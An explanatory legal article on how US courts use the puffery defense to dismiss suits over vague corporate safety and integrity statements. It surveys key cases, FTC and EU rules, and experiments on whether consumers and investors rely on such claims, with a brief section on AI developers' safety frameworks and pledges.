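# Puffery and aspirational-statement defenses against liability for corporate safety pledges

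## How a safety statement becomes the subject of a lawsuit

In United States law, puffery is a statement so vague or boastful that courts assume no reasonable person would rely on it. A company is not liable for puffery, even if it is untrue. Judges first developed the idea in cases about merchants praising their goods. Large companies now raise it as a defense when investors, customers, competitors or government agencies sue them over general assurances, including that their products are safe.

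Ford Motor Company's trouble with the Explorer, a sport utility vehicle, shows how such a suit comes about. Ford sold more than six million Explorers and fitted them with Bridgestone/Firestone ATX tires, which sometimes came apart on the road. Ford faced five lawsuits over these failures by 1993 and fifty by 1999. It replaced the tires on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela before it joined Bridgestone in announcing a wider recall in August 2000. Meanwhile, it told the public that at Ford "quality comes first", that it was "a worldwide leader in automotive safety" and that it wanted to make customers' lives safer.

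People who had bought Ford stock in the two and a half years around these events then sued over the company's statements, which they said had hidden the danger from people buying the stock. The pension fund of Chicago's public school teachers led the suit, which did not seek compensation for anyone's injuries. The investors lost before any trial. In *In re Ford Motor Company Securities Litigation* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, listed thirteen statements about quality, safety and good citizenship and held that all of them were puffery or hyperbole, "not material, even if they were misleading". The judges observed that every public company praises its products and its objectives. The claims over three more specific remarks, about the Explorer and its accidents, failed because the remarks were opinions and the investors had not shown that the speakers disbelieved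 them.

A statement is *actionable* if it can support a lawsuit when it proves false or misleading. It is *material* if a reasonable investor or buyer would take it into account. Puffery is not actionable because it is not material. The judges in Ford's case did not have to decide whether quality did come first at Ford, because they thought no reasonable investor would have given the sentence any weight.

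### From sellers' talk to corporate assurances

The defense is much older than securities law. The England and Wales Court of Appeal considered it in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in December 1892 and reported in 1893. The company had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times daily for two weeks. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company argued that the advertisement was a mere puff and too vague to bind anyone.

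Lord Justice Lindley rejected the first point because the advertisement also said that the company had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". He reasoned that the only purpose of mentioning the deposit was to tell readers that this was not a puff. He accepted that the advertisement was partly vague, since it set no limit on how long the protection would last, and he found two or three sensible ways of reading it. But Carlill won on any of them, so the uncertainty did not help the company. Lord Justice Bowen added that a person who makes extravagant promises probably does so because it pays, and that their extravagance is no reason to release him from them.

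*Carlill* is a contract case, and the suits that matter here are mostly about deception. But it shows why judges might treat a claim as a serious statement rather than a boast. The advertisement named a bank and a sum of money that a reader could have checked.

The classic American account of puffery comes from a deceit case, the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). Simmons, primarily a furniture company, had sold its vacuum cleaner business to Vulcan Metals for $75,000. The machines proved nearly worthless. Vulcan complained that Simmons's representatives had both praised what the cleaner could do and said that it had never been put on the market.

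Learned Hand, then a trial judge sitting with the appeals court, wrote the opinion. He rejected the usual explanation, that sellers may say what they like so long as it is opinion and not fact. He reasoned that a person who states an opinion asserts that he holds it, and has lied if he does not. Hand thought the better reason was that there is some talk "which no sensible man takes seriously", and he compared it to the claims of campaign managers before an election. So the praise was not actionable, even if Simmons knew it to be false. The claim about the market could be actionable, because agents in the West had in fact stocked the cleaner and tried to sell it, mostly without success, and a jury could well find that a buyer would have wanted to know that.

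Hand attached a condition to the rule. Vulcan was a company buying a business, and it had every chance to test the machine. He said the answer might be different between a manufacturer and an ordinary customer. In Ford's case, the Sixth Circuit kept the rule but dropped the condition, and did not consider whether stockholders could have inspected the tires.

By then the defense had spread well beyond sales of goods. In *The Best Puffery Article Ever*, Hoffman (2006) traces it through advertising, securities, warranty and promise cases. He opens with a student who chose a law school partly for the "friendly interaction" its dean had advertised. After a professor shouted at him for coming to class unprepared and the school dismissed him for low grades, the student sued for fraud and won before a jury. The appeals court overturned the verdict because the dean's phrase was akin to puffing. Hoffman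 argues that judges in all these fields look for a false fact that the seller stated or implied, and that if they find none, they assume nobody was misled.

### Four ways to sue over words

A plaintiff who wants to sue over a safety statement, as opposed to an accident, has four main routes.

| Route | Who sues | What they must prove | Intent | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud: Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Investors who bought or sold the securities; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material false or misleading statement in connection with a purchase or sale; investors must also prove that it caused their loss | Yes (scienter) | Yes for investors, though courts often presume it; no for the SEC |
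| False statements in offering documents: Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Investors who bought securities issued under the document | A material misstatement or omission in the registration statement | No | Usually no |
| False advertising: Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act | Competitors | A false or misleading statement of fact in advertising that is material to buyers, deceives or tends to deceive many of them, and injures the competitor | No | The competitor need not have relied; its injury must come from buyers' deception |
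| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, under many state statutes, consumers | A material statement or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Generally no | No for agencies; some states require it of consumers |

*Scienter*, in the first row, is the state of mind that securities fraud requires. The defendant must have known that a statement was false or been reckless about it; carelessness is not enough. The Sixth Circuit describes recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", where the danger was so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it. Investors must also show reliance, but courts presume that the price of a widely traded stock reflected the company's public statements and that buyers relied on that price. A pension fund therefore need not prove that one of its managers read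 the sentence about quality.

Section 11 covers the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells securities to the public. If a company copies a safety assurance from its website into that document, plaintiffs suing under Section 11 don't have to prove scienter. The company can still argue that the assurance is puffery, since the misstatement must be material.

In securities law, a judge considers how a hypothetical reasonable investor would understand a statement. Under advertising law, competitors and the FTC can win by showing that a substantial number of actual buyers were likely to be misled, even if most were not. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, says that almost any court would grant relief if 25% of consumers were deceived, after subtracting the confusion found in a control group. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just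 "Voluntary"*, a law firm's commentary on AI companies' 2023 pledges, explains that the FTC considers implied as well as express claims and judges the net impression they leave on a reasonable consumer. States have powers nearly identical to the FTC's.

A securities fraud claim over a misleading safety statement can therefore fail for lack of scienter, while the same statement still supports a case by a state attorney general. A finding of puffery hurts plaintiffs more than a failure to prove scienter, because it means the statement was immaterial, and materiality is part of every claim in the table.

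### Why judges usually decide the question at the start

A *motion to dismiss* is a defendant's request to end a case at the start. The court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the defendant argues that it should win anyway. If the investors alleged with enough supporting detail that Ford knew about the tires, the court accepts that as true when deciding the motion.

Puffery suits this stage well because a judge can often decide whether a statement is too vague to matter by reading it, while deciding whether it was false, or who knew, requires evidence. Judges are supposed to be cautious, since materiality is ordinarily a question for a jury. Under the test in Ford's case, a court may dismiss on this ground only if "reasonable minds could not differ" about the statement's unimportance. In practice, judges often make that finding without surveys or testimony about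 how investors read the words.

Congress made the early stage matter even more in securities cases. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and plead facts that give rise to a strong inference of scienter. It also halts discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, while a motion to dismiss is pending, with narrow exceptions for preserving evidence and preventing undue prejudice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Breadth of PSLRA Stay* (2026) describes a July 2026 decision by a federal trial court in New York in a suit by investors in Philips, which had recalled breathing devices. The court applied the halt even though some of the claims had already survived one motion and the parties had finished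 gathering the facts.

Investors must usually plead what executives knew without having seen their emails. Ford's investors had more evidence than most, because Congress had held hearings on the tires and lawyers in an injury case had questioned witnesses, so their complaint ran to 77 detailed pages. The detail made no difference to the thirteen statements. Even if proof of what Ford knew showed that "quality comes first" was insincere, it could not make the phrase more specific.

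Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the economic consultancy NERA showing that defendants moved to dismiss 96% of the securities class actions filed and resolved between 2016 and 2025. Courts granted 62% of the motions they decided and denied the other 38% at least in part. The figures cover every ground for dismissal, including weak scienter allegations, so they give no rate for puffery alone. Because many suits end in dismissal or settlement, the ruling on the motion is the only one a court will make on many corporate statements. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, by Flores, Starykh and Velikova, counts 234 suits that ended in 2025, 155 by dismissal and 79 by settlement.

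Some safety statements survive a motion to dismiss. After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing promised to improve safety and to stop moving unfinished planes down the assembly line. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the stock fell 8% on the next trading day. Investors sued over statements about safety, workplace culture, production and compliance. Stempel, writing for Reuters, counted 40 of them, and according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* (2026), all survived the motion to dismiss. But in July 2026 the appeals court ruled that the investors could not proceed as a class, because they had not settled on a way to calculate damages. In a separate investor suit, *College Retirement Equities Fund v. Boeing Co.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted most of Boeing's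 motion to dismiss in March 2026.

Courts occasionally let a jury decide whether a statement is puffery. *Room for Optimism* (Kravitz, 2009), a survey of appeals court rulings on puffery, includes the criminal conviction of Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron. Skilling had called Enron's businesses "uniquely strong franchises" and argued on appeal that the jury should never have considered such phrases. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, saying a reasonable jury could find that the statements contradicted the facts and Skilling's own beliefs.

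The automatic halt to discovery applies only to private securities suits. The FTC and state attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they decide whether to sue, so they may already know the facts behind a vague statement by the time a judge reads it.

### Safety frameworks for AI

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Such documents mix descriptions of tests and safeguards with statements of aim and belief, so a court could find a specific, checkable claim on one page and puffery on the next. The law firm Kelley Drye found the same mixture in the pledges that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made at the White House in July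 2023. The firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left wiggle room, but it thought some of the pledges were specific enough for the FTC to enforce immediately, such as those to test models internally and externally and to report their capabilities and limitations publicly. This was a prediction, and the precedents the firm cited concerned privacy programs and advertising codes. The firm also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which don't produce rulings on how vague a pledge must be to escape enforcement.

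## When a statement is too vague to sue over

Courts give two reasons for rejecting claims over vague statements, and they often treat the two as one. A statement may be *unverifiable*, meaning no evidence could show it to be true or false, or *immaterial*, meaning it would not influence a reasonable person's decision, whether or not it can be verified.

A statement can be puffery even if it is verifiable. In a 1990 case, the Third Circuit gave two examples of puffery: a broker calling a bond "marvelous" and a broker telling a customer "You cannot lose." The court considered the first too vague to rely on and the second too exaggerated, in a passage the Eleventh Circuit later quoted in *Carvelli v. Ocwen Fin. Corp.* (2019). Both remarks were immaterial, even though a default would prove "You cannot lose" false.

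Whether a statement is challenged as unverifiable or as immaterial matters to a plaintiff who has good evidence. Nobody can prove an unverifiable statement false, so the claim fails however much listeners cared about the statement. If the objection is that the statement was immaterial, proving it false is not enough. The plaintiff has to show that it would have mattered to people, perhaps with a survey or the movement of a share price.

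Lawyers and judges seldom separate whether a statement is too vague to prove false from whether buyers would rely on it. JD Supra's *Puff … Puff … Sue?* quotes a rule from the legal encyclopedia *American Jurisprudence*, which defines puffery partly as superlatives whose truth "cannot be precisely determined". The rule adds that a buyer "cannot have relied" on such talk "and has no right to do so". It thus moves from the statement's wording to whether buyers rely on it, and then to whether they are entitled to. In a ruling on boasts from YouTube's official blog, the federal trial court for the Northern District of California said that a statement is puffery if it is either extremely unlikely to make consumers rely on it or too vague to prove false.

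Courts in securities cases also give different reasons for the puffery defense. In *Carlucci v. Han*, the case that opens *Puffery on the Market* (2016), a federal court in Virginia held that a chief executive's optimistic remarks "do not demonstrate falsity". According to the article, though, courts mainly justify the defense by saying that reasonable investors do not rely on puffery.

### The test for buyers

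Courts in advertising cases often use the test from the Ninth Circuit's *Newcal Industries v. Ikon Office Solution* (2008). IKON leased copiers to businesses, and Newcal competed for the same customers. Newcal accused IKON of fraudulently extending customers' contracts and of making five false or misleading statements.

The court agreed with the trial judge that IKON's statement that its contracts offered "flexibility" and would lower copying costs was puffery. But it revived the claim over a promise of "95% up-time service", because whether IKON delivered 95% was a question of fact. It also revived the claim over an assurance that contracts would end after sixty months. Newcal alleged that IKON already intended to extend them, and the judges said this claim might depend on what IKON knew when it gave the assurance.

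The judges described puffery as a claim "extremely unlikely to induce consumer reliance" and looked at how specific a claim was to decide whether it qualified. A quantifiable statement about a product's "specific or absolute characteristics" may be actionable, but a general, subjective one is not. In *Edmundson v. Procter & Gamble*, a case about razor cartridges, the Ninth Circuit added "unverifiable" to its description of puffery. In *Vitt v. Apple* (2011), where a buyer complained about a laptop's durability, the same court quoted an older formula, under which an actionable statement must make a "specific and measurable claim, capable of being proved false", or one that people could reasonably interpret as objective fact.

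Courts can treat a claim as puffery even if anyone can check it, despite what these formulas suggest. In *Cook, Perkiss and Liehe, Inc. v. Northern California Collection Service Inc* (1990), which the Newcal judges relied on, a law firm sued a debt collection agency over an advertisement in which the agency complained about lawyers' fees and called itself "the low cost commercial collection experts". For the purposes of the appeal, the Ninth Circuit accepted that this implied the same services as lawyers at a lower price. The court still called the claim puffery because it was a general assertion of superiority without detailed facts.

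Yet anyone could have compared the agency's prices with those of law firms. The judges also cited an earlier ruling that it was puffery to call lamps "far brighter than any lamp ever before offered for home movies", although brightness is easy to measure. In a case about appliance recycling, the Ninth Circuit (2010) ruled that claims of a "unique" system with "unprecedented" results were puffery, although a single rival with the same system would have disproved "unique". In practice, judges ask whether the seller named a particular figure or feature, and a broad comparison often fails that test even if a buyer could check it.

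### The test for investors

The Second Circuit gave the standard statement of the rule for investors in *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase Co* (2009). Shareholders alleged that JPMorgan Chase had helped Enron disguise loans as commodity trades. Over the same period, the bank called its risk management "highly disciplined" and said that it "set the standard" for integrity. After Enron collapsed, a Senate investigation concluded that the bank had knowingly assisted in sham transactions, and the bank's stock fell.

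The court considered a misstatement material if the truth would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. It found the bank's statements "too general to cause a reasonable investor to rely upon them".

The shareholders replied that an investment bank depends on its reputation, so what it says about its integrity must matter to anyone buying its stock. The judges accepted that the reputation was "undeniably important" but said that the shareholders had confused the importance of the reputation with the importance of statements about it. Investors want to know whether a bank controls its risks, but a statement that its controls are "highly disciplined" doesn't help them much, since almost every investment bank says something similar. The same reasoning explains how the judges in Ford's case could treat statements about safety as immaterial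 even though the safety of the Explorer obviously affected the company's value.

In another case, the investors had evidence that the company knew of misconduct when it praised its own ethics. SAIC, a government contractor, was building a timekeeping system for New York City's employees. Two people on the project took kickbacks from a staffing company for every hour its consultants worked, which gave them a reason to hire too many consultants and inflate their hours. SAIC billed the city about $635 million for work initially budgeted at $63 million. On March 9, 2011, SAIC's auditors reported internally on one man's improper timekeeping. That same month, the company praised its "culture of high ethical standards" in its annual report.

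Investors argued that such praise becomes actionable when a company knows facts that undermine it. In *Indiana Public Retirement System v. SAIC, Inc.* (2016), the Second Circuit disagreed, quoting an earlier ruling that even if statements were "knowingly and verifiably false", this "does not cure their generality". As the word "verifiably" shows, the judges rejected the claim because the statements were immaterial, even assuming investors could prove them false.

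The court did revive the investors' claims that SAIC had broken accounting and SEC disclosure rules by leaving its potential liability to the city out of a March 2011 filing, and it relied on what the company knew to find a strong inference of scienter. The judges also left open that a company might be liable for a statement about its integrity if it presents its reputation as central to its financial condition or uses the statement to distinguish itself from specified competitors.

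### The defense, step by step

A company that raises the puffery defense is making an argument of roughly this form:

1. The statement is general. It gives no specific or measurable fact.
2. Reasonable people do not rely on general statements.
3. A statement that no reasonable person would rely on is immaterial.
4. The law gives no remedy for an immaterial statement, even if the speaker knew it was false.
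5. A judge can tell that a statement is of this kind by reading it, without evidence about the people it was meant for.

So the judge should dismiss the claim at the start.

Premise 1, that the statement gives no specific fact, depends on how much of the surrounding text the judge reads with it. According to ANA's *Use of Puffery in Advertising*, a guide from an advertisers' trade association, lawyers often cite a case about the pizza chain Papa John's to argue that a slogan that is puffery on its own can mislead when a company combines it with more specific claims. A plaintiff will therefore want the judge to read a general assurance with the surrounding text, while the company will usually want it read alone.

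Premise 2 is a claim about how people behave that researchers have tested in experiments, but Tushnet points out that courts adopted it without evidence. She adds that it is partly a judgment about how consumers ought to behave, which takes attention away from what advertisers ought to say. The judges in the JPMorgan case gave a better reason, which was that nearly all banks make the same claims. If every company in an industry says it is careful, the statement can't help an investor choose between them. This reasoning covers only claims that rivals also make, which may be why the SAIC judges made an exception for a company that compares itself with named competitors. It also doesn't apply to an investor who is deciding whether to buy bank stocks at all and might believe the whole industry's claims.

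Premise 3 looks true by definition, but a judge can inadvertently apply a stricter standard. In the JPMorgan case, the court reasoned that investors would not treat the bank's statements as a guarantee that it would never do anything to harm its reputation. That is surely right, but a statement can be material without being a guarantee. Investors pay for an analyst's earnings estimate, which guarantees nothing, because it changes their view of what is likely.

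Premise 4, that it makes no difference whether the speaker knew the statement was false, is well established in securities law. In *Carvelli*, the Eleventh Circuit held that bad faith is irrelevant to whether a statement is "so airy as to be insignificant". The court quoted a well-known torts textbook's description of the rule as letting a seller "lie his head off" if he avoids specifics. It reasoned that the materiality requirement stops disgruntled investors from suing over every minor misstatement. That aim is reasonable, but it is a poor fit for deliberate lies, because executives who say something reassuring that they know to be false presumably expect it to reassure somebody, which is some evidence that it would.

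### Whether a judge or a jury should decide

Courts disagree most about the fifth premise. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court said that judging what a reasonable shareholder would infer from a set of facts, and how much those inferences would matter to him, is "peculiarly" a job for the trier of fact, usually a jury. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality* accordingly leaves materiality to the jurors.

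The law firm in *Cook, Perkiss* wanted to present evidence that the collection agency's advertisement could have misled the public. The Ninth Circuit refused, saying that whether a claim is fact or puffery is a legal question, and that it could think of "no sound reason" why trial judges should not decide it on a motion to dismiss.

Letting a judge decide whether a statement is puffery works well if puffery means an unverifiable statement, because the judge can tell from the words whether there is anything to check. It works less well if puffery means a statement that people ignore, since judges have no special knowledge of what people ignore.

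The Eleventh Circuit took a middle position in *Carvelli*. Ocwen processed mortgage payments and handled foreclosures for lenders. According to the complaint, its software recorded inaccurate information for up to 90% of the loans in the system, and a former head of its mortgage business called it "an absolute train wreck". After settling with regulators, Ocwen told investors that it was devoting "substantial resources" to compliance and risk management, and that its investments there were "now mature and delivering improved results". Its stock fell 53.9% the day a federal regulator sued it again in 2017.

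The judges called Ocwen's statements "quintessential puffery", but wrote that sounding like puffery is a strong indicator that a statement is immaterial, "not necessarily a clincher". A judge must still consider the possibility, "however remote", that a reasonable investor would attach importance to the statement in context. The judge should dismiss the claim only if reasonable minds could not differ about the statement's importance, the same standard the Sixth Circuit stated in Ford's case.

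The caveat did not help Ocwen's investors, who argued that talk of progress was misleading when the software had not changed. The court replied that the market already knew about Ocwen's regulatory troubles, which the company had discussed in its filings and on calls with investors. The investors had also quoted one of Ocwen's claims of progress without the end of the sentence, where the company admitted that "there is more work to be done". A company with a hidden problem would have a harder time with this part of the test.

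### How regulators treat exaggeration

The FTC reasons differently about several of these premises. In October 1983 its chairman, James Miller, sent a letter to a House committee chairman to explain when the agency considers a practice deceptive. Two commissioners dissented. Under the policy that the FTC (1983) set out, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
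- It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The FTC reads an advertisement as a whole to find its "net impression." Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. If reasonable consumers could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* applies the same approach.

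Under its 1983 policy, the FTC generally does not pursue puffing, meaning obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers "do not take seriously", but it does pursue exaggerations that they believe. One company had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The commissioners conceded that people use "miracle" for things "short of changing water into wine". They still rejected the defense because, alongside the company's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make consumers more willing to believe that the antenna was superior.

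The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business would not pay to promote something it thought consumers didn't care about. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety, and of claims the seller knew, or should have known, were false, because the seller must have meant them to have an effect. This last presumption is almost the reverse of the rule in the SAIC case, where the company's knowledge had no bearing on whether its statements were material. A company could still argue to the FTC that consumers would not take "safety comes first" seriously, but it would have more trouble arguing that consumers don't care about safety claims.

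Under Article 5 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (Directive 2005/29/EC, 2005), the ban on unfair practices does not affect the "common and legitimate" advertising practice of making exaggerated statements or statements not meant literally. This allowance comes at the end of a paragraph that protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, so the drafters evidently had in mind customers who might believe a hyperbole. The wording fits "You cannot lose" better than a vague assurance about quality. Under Article 6 of the same directive, even factually correct information is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase. National authorities enforce these rules, which protect consumers, not investors.

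### Similar sentences on opposite sides of the line

The lamp and copier examples below come from actual rulings. The gadget example adapts a hypothetical from *Carvelli*. The other two apply distinctions that judges drew in the Ocwen and SAIC cases, but no court has ruled on those exact pairs.

| Probably puffery | Probably specific enough to sue over | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Our lamps are "far brighter than any lamp ever before offered for home movies". | Our lamps have "35,000 candle power and 10-hour life". | Figures for brightness and lifespan |
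| Our copier contracts give you flexibility and lower costs. | Our copier contracts give you 95% up-time. | A rate of service |
| We believe our product is the best on the market. | We believe our product, which contains a new 2019 gadget, is the best on the market. | An embedded fact, meaning a checkable claim inside a vague sentence: the gadget may be a refurbished one from 2015 |
| We devote substantial resources to complying with the regulations. | We comply with the regulations. | A result in place of an effort |
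| We have a reputation for the highest integrity. | Our reputation for integrity is why we win the contracts that provide most of our revenue. | A link to the company's finances |

A claim can be specific without a number. In a 1983 decision excerpted by Alexi, a legal research company, the California Supreme Court recalled an earlier case about a golf training device with a ball attached. The manufacturer had said that the device was "completely safe" and that the ball would not hit the player, and the court had treated both claims as statements of fact. Because "completely" ruled out any risk, one injured golfer was enough to show that the claim was false.

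## Whether people rely on vague assurances

The puffery defense assumes that reasonable people pay no attention to vague praise. Marketing researchers have tested this assumption on consumers since the 1970s, and a few legal scholars have tested it on investors. The results are mixed, partly because "relying" on a statement can mean believing it, thinking better of a product after hearing it, or paying more because of it, and evidence of one doesn't establish the others.

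### Experiments on consumers

In 1980 Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll showed consumers five commercials containing puffs, then asked them what the commercials claimed and whether those claims were true. According to *Puffery on the Market*, an average of 80.5% of the sample perceived the literal puffs, and 44.7% perceived claims that the puffs only implied. Fewer people believed them, with Hoffman giving averages of 39.6% for the puffs and 11% for the implied facts. In a later study, the same researchers found that people believed puffs such as "makes hair look terrific" about as often as factual claims such as "helps control dandruff".

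Many people therefore do not dismiss puffs automatically, but they can believe a puff without being fooled by it. In the first study, 69% believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice", and some of them presumably believed it because they had used the shampoo. The implied facts matter more to a lawsuit because they can be false, but 11% is well below the 25% at which Tushnet thinks almost any court would grant relief.

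*Processing Exaggerated Advertising Claims* (Cowley, 2006) found that participants recognized exaggerated claims as less credible than factual ones but still rated the brand more highly after reading them. One theory in psychology is that people must briefly accept a claim to understand it, and that rejecting it afterwards doesn't remove the whole effect. If that is right, judges are correct that people see through puffery but wrong to infer that it has no effect on them.

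More recent experiments have found weaker effects. In *Exploring Variations of Hyperbole and Puffery in Advertising* (Stern and Callister, 2020), 597 people each rated one of 20 advertisements. Hyperbole produced the highest ratings for liking, product quality and intention to buy, although people also thought it the most deceptive. Ordinary puffery did barely better than plain advertisements. *When Do Consumers Believe Puffery Claims?* reports two experiments in which puffery had a weak overall effect that varied with how familiar the brand was and how often the claim appeared. This fits a study Hoffman describes, in which experience with a product was the most important factor in whether people believed puffery about it. A judge who reads a sentence on its own can't take account of familiarity, repetition or experience.

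Some evidence also comes from a real market. African Marketing Confederation's *Are vague claims good for your brand?* (2026) describes University of Missouri research that found puffery benefits hosts on Airbnb. Outside an experiment, though, it is harder to rule out that hosts who write glowing descriptions also have nicer homes.

*Consumers have mixed reactions to puffery in advertising* (2010) describes research by Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer, who used "puffery" in a slightly different sense, for details that are presented as important but are inconsequential and often meaningless, such as an obscure scientific ingredient. These details made an advertisement more persuasive when readers thought it was meant for people who knew more than they did, for instance because it appeared in a professional magazine. Readers who considered themselves as knowledgeable as the intended audience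 were unmoved or put off. Xu told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people who suspect manipulation "may react negatively and lose trust" (*Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*). An ordinary investor reading a technical safety document is more like the first group, and may assume that an empty phrase means something to engineers.

### How talk that nobody can check might persuade

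Companies spend a lot on puffery, which would be odd if everyone ignored it. *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) offers an explanation of how puffery can influence buyers even if they aren't gullible. In its economic model, a seller who talks up one quality of a product implicitly talks down the others.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a carmaker knows how its car scores on safety and on speed, each from 0 to 1. Buyers know only that every score is equally likely, so they expect 0.5 on each. The company then announces that safety is the car's real strength. If buyers take this to mean that safety is the higher score, they should now expect about 0.67 for safety and 0.33 for speed, the averages for the higher and lower of two random scores. The announcement therefore makes the car less attractive to buyers who want speed.

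A boast about a product's safety can be credible because it implies that the product is weaker in other ways, which puts off some buyers. Suppose half the buyers care only about safety and half only about speed, and the company can't tell them apart. It would gain as much from boasting about speed as about safety, so it has no reason to lie about which is the product's stronger point. But if it knew that a particular buyer wanted safety, it would always boast about safety, and the buyer would learn nothing from the boast.

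The boast's effect on car sales depends on what rivals offer. If a rival offers 0.6 on whichever quality a buyer cares about, no buyers choose the company's car before the boast and half do afterwards. If the rival offers only 0.4, all buyers choose the company's car before the boast and half switch to the rival afterwards. *Persuasive Puffery* therefore concludes that puffery increases sales when a sale was unlikely to begin with.

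Under this model, "we put safety ahead of speed" can be informative because it concedes that speed comes second. A company that claims to lead on both safety and speed makes no such concession, and neither does a bank that claims to have integrity, since no customer is looking for a bank without it. The model therefore gives some support to the judges' view in the JPMorgan case that such claims are too common to matter.

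In *Puffery as Occlusion*, Bao, Dukes and Xiao treat puffery as pure noise that buyers do not believe. They find that it can still change what people buy, but only if buyers have limited attention and already lean towards the product. Noise makes the useful part of a message harder to find, so a buyer who is already inclined to buy may not look for it. If this happens in practice, a statement can affect decisions even though nobody relies on it, and the usual test for puffery would miss the effect.

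### Experiments on investors

Investors might be more careful than shampoo buyers, or they might have better reasons to take vague assurances seriously. The law professor Jennifer O'Hare argued for the second view in *The Resurrection of the Dodo* (1998), written when the puffery defense was returning to securities cases after decades of disuse. In a passage quoted at length in Padfield's *Is Puffery Material to Investors?*, O'Hare observes that executives describing a company's health weigh many facts and reduce them to a word like "strong" or "improving". Investors want that summary most of all, and they can't produce it themselves because they don't have the facts. O'Hare concluded that judges should not rule a statement about the present immaterial for vagueness alone, but should also consider its context.

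This seems right about safety. Investors can't read a company's internal test results, so an honest opinion from someone who has read them is useful.

In *Eisenstadt v. Centel* (1997), a company auctioning itself said that the process was going "very smoothly" when bidders were showing little interest. The Seventh Circuit held that investors should not attach significance to this, because everybody knows that sellers "look and talk on the bright side". If executives say "smoothly" however the auction is going, investors learn nothing from the word. But executives are freer to say it because courts treat it as puffery, so the rule helps to produce the optimistic talk that judges use to justify it.

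Padfield took five statements from four cases in which appeals courts had found puffery, changed the companies' names, and asked 202 students and law professors whether each statement would be important in deciding whether to buy the stock. He counted the 45 respondents who had ever made their own investment decision as reasonable investors.

| Statement that a court called puffery | Investors who considered it important |
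|---|---|
| General Physics expected its market to grow 10% to 30% a year | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Demand for a Tellabs product was "exceeding our expectations" | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Novell's merger was progressing "faster than we thought it would" | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Burlington Coat Factory believed its earnings could keep growing faster than its sales | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Tellabs felt "very, very good about the robust growth we're experiencing" | 15 of 45 (33%) |

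The order of the statements partly supports the judges, since the one with figures came first and the one about feelings came last. But a third of these investors disagreed with the judges about even the vaguest statement, on which reasonable minds supposedly could not differ.

The survey has obvious weaknesses, several of which Padfield admits. He surveyed people he was already in contact with, and 39 of the 45 investors were students. He also asked them whether each statement was important, which drew their attention to it and probably made it seem more important.

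Adi Osovsky avoided the last problem in *Puffery on the Market* by observing what people did. Osovsky gave 465 investors short disclosures from four fictional companies and asked them to divide an imaginary $10,000 among the companies. Some investors read puffery in all four disclosures, and some read none. The main comparison was between two other groups, each of which read puffery from two companies and neutral statements from the other two.

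Puffery made a significant difference for only one company, a start-up that planned to turn plastic waste into oil. The company claimed that Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and others were interested in investing and that Bill Clinton had agreed to affiliate himself with it. Investors gave it an average of $2,974 when it made these claims and $2,240 when it did not. The claims came from *Carlucci v. Han*, where the court had called them puffery, but they are specific enough to check, for example by asking Clinton. The result suggests that the court misapplied the doctrine more than that the doctrine is wrong.

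The closest thing to a safety assurance was a mortgage lender's claim to have "best-of-class governance" and a "very high degree of ethics". Investors who read this claim gave the lender $1,556, compared with $1,407 from those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Osovsky concluded that courts are right in most instances. That is a little strong for an experiment of this size, because the standard errors for the lender are consistent with anything from about $230 less to $530 more, and the upper figure would be an increase of over a third.

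Vague statements may also matter after something goes wrong. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes research co-written by the management professor Miles Zachary, which found that investors punished misconduct more severely if the company had advertised its values beforehand. They were more forgiving if the company's prospects were good. The harsher punishment suggests that investors had noticed the company's statements about its values.

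### What courts do with the evidence

Judges rarely consult research of this kind. In *Puffery on the Market*, Osovsky also examined 233 federal securities rulings from 2009 to 2013 that used the word "puffery". Courts accepted the defense in 171 of them, or 73%, and most simply labeled the statement vague or optimistic and cited older cases. Many said that investors do not rely on such statements, but none explained how the court knew. *The "Duty" to Be a Rational Shareholder* (Hoffman, 2006) found that courts dismissed claims as immaterial in half of the opinions that considered materiality, a question usually meant for juries.

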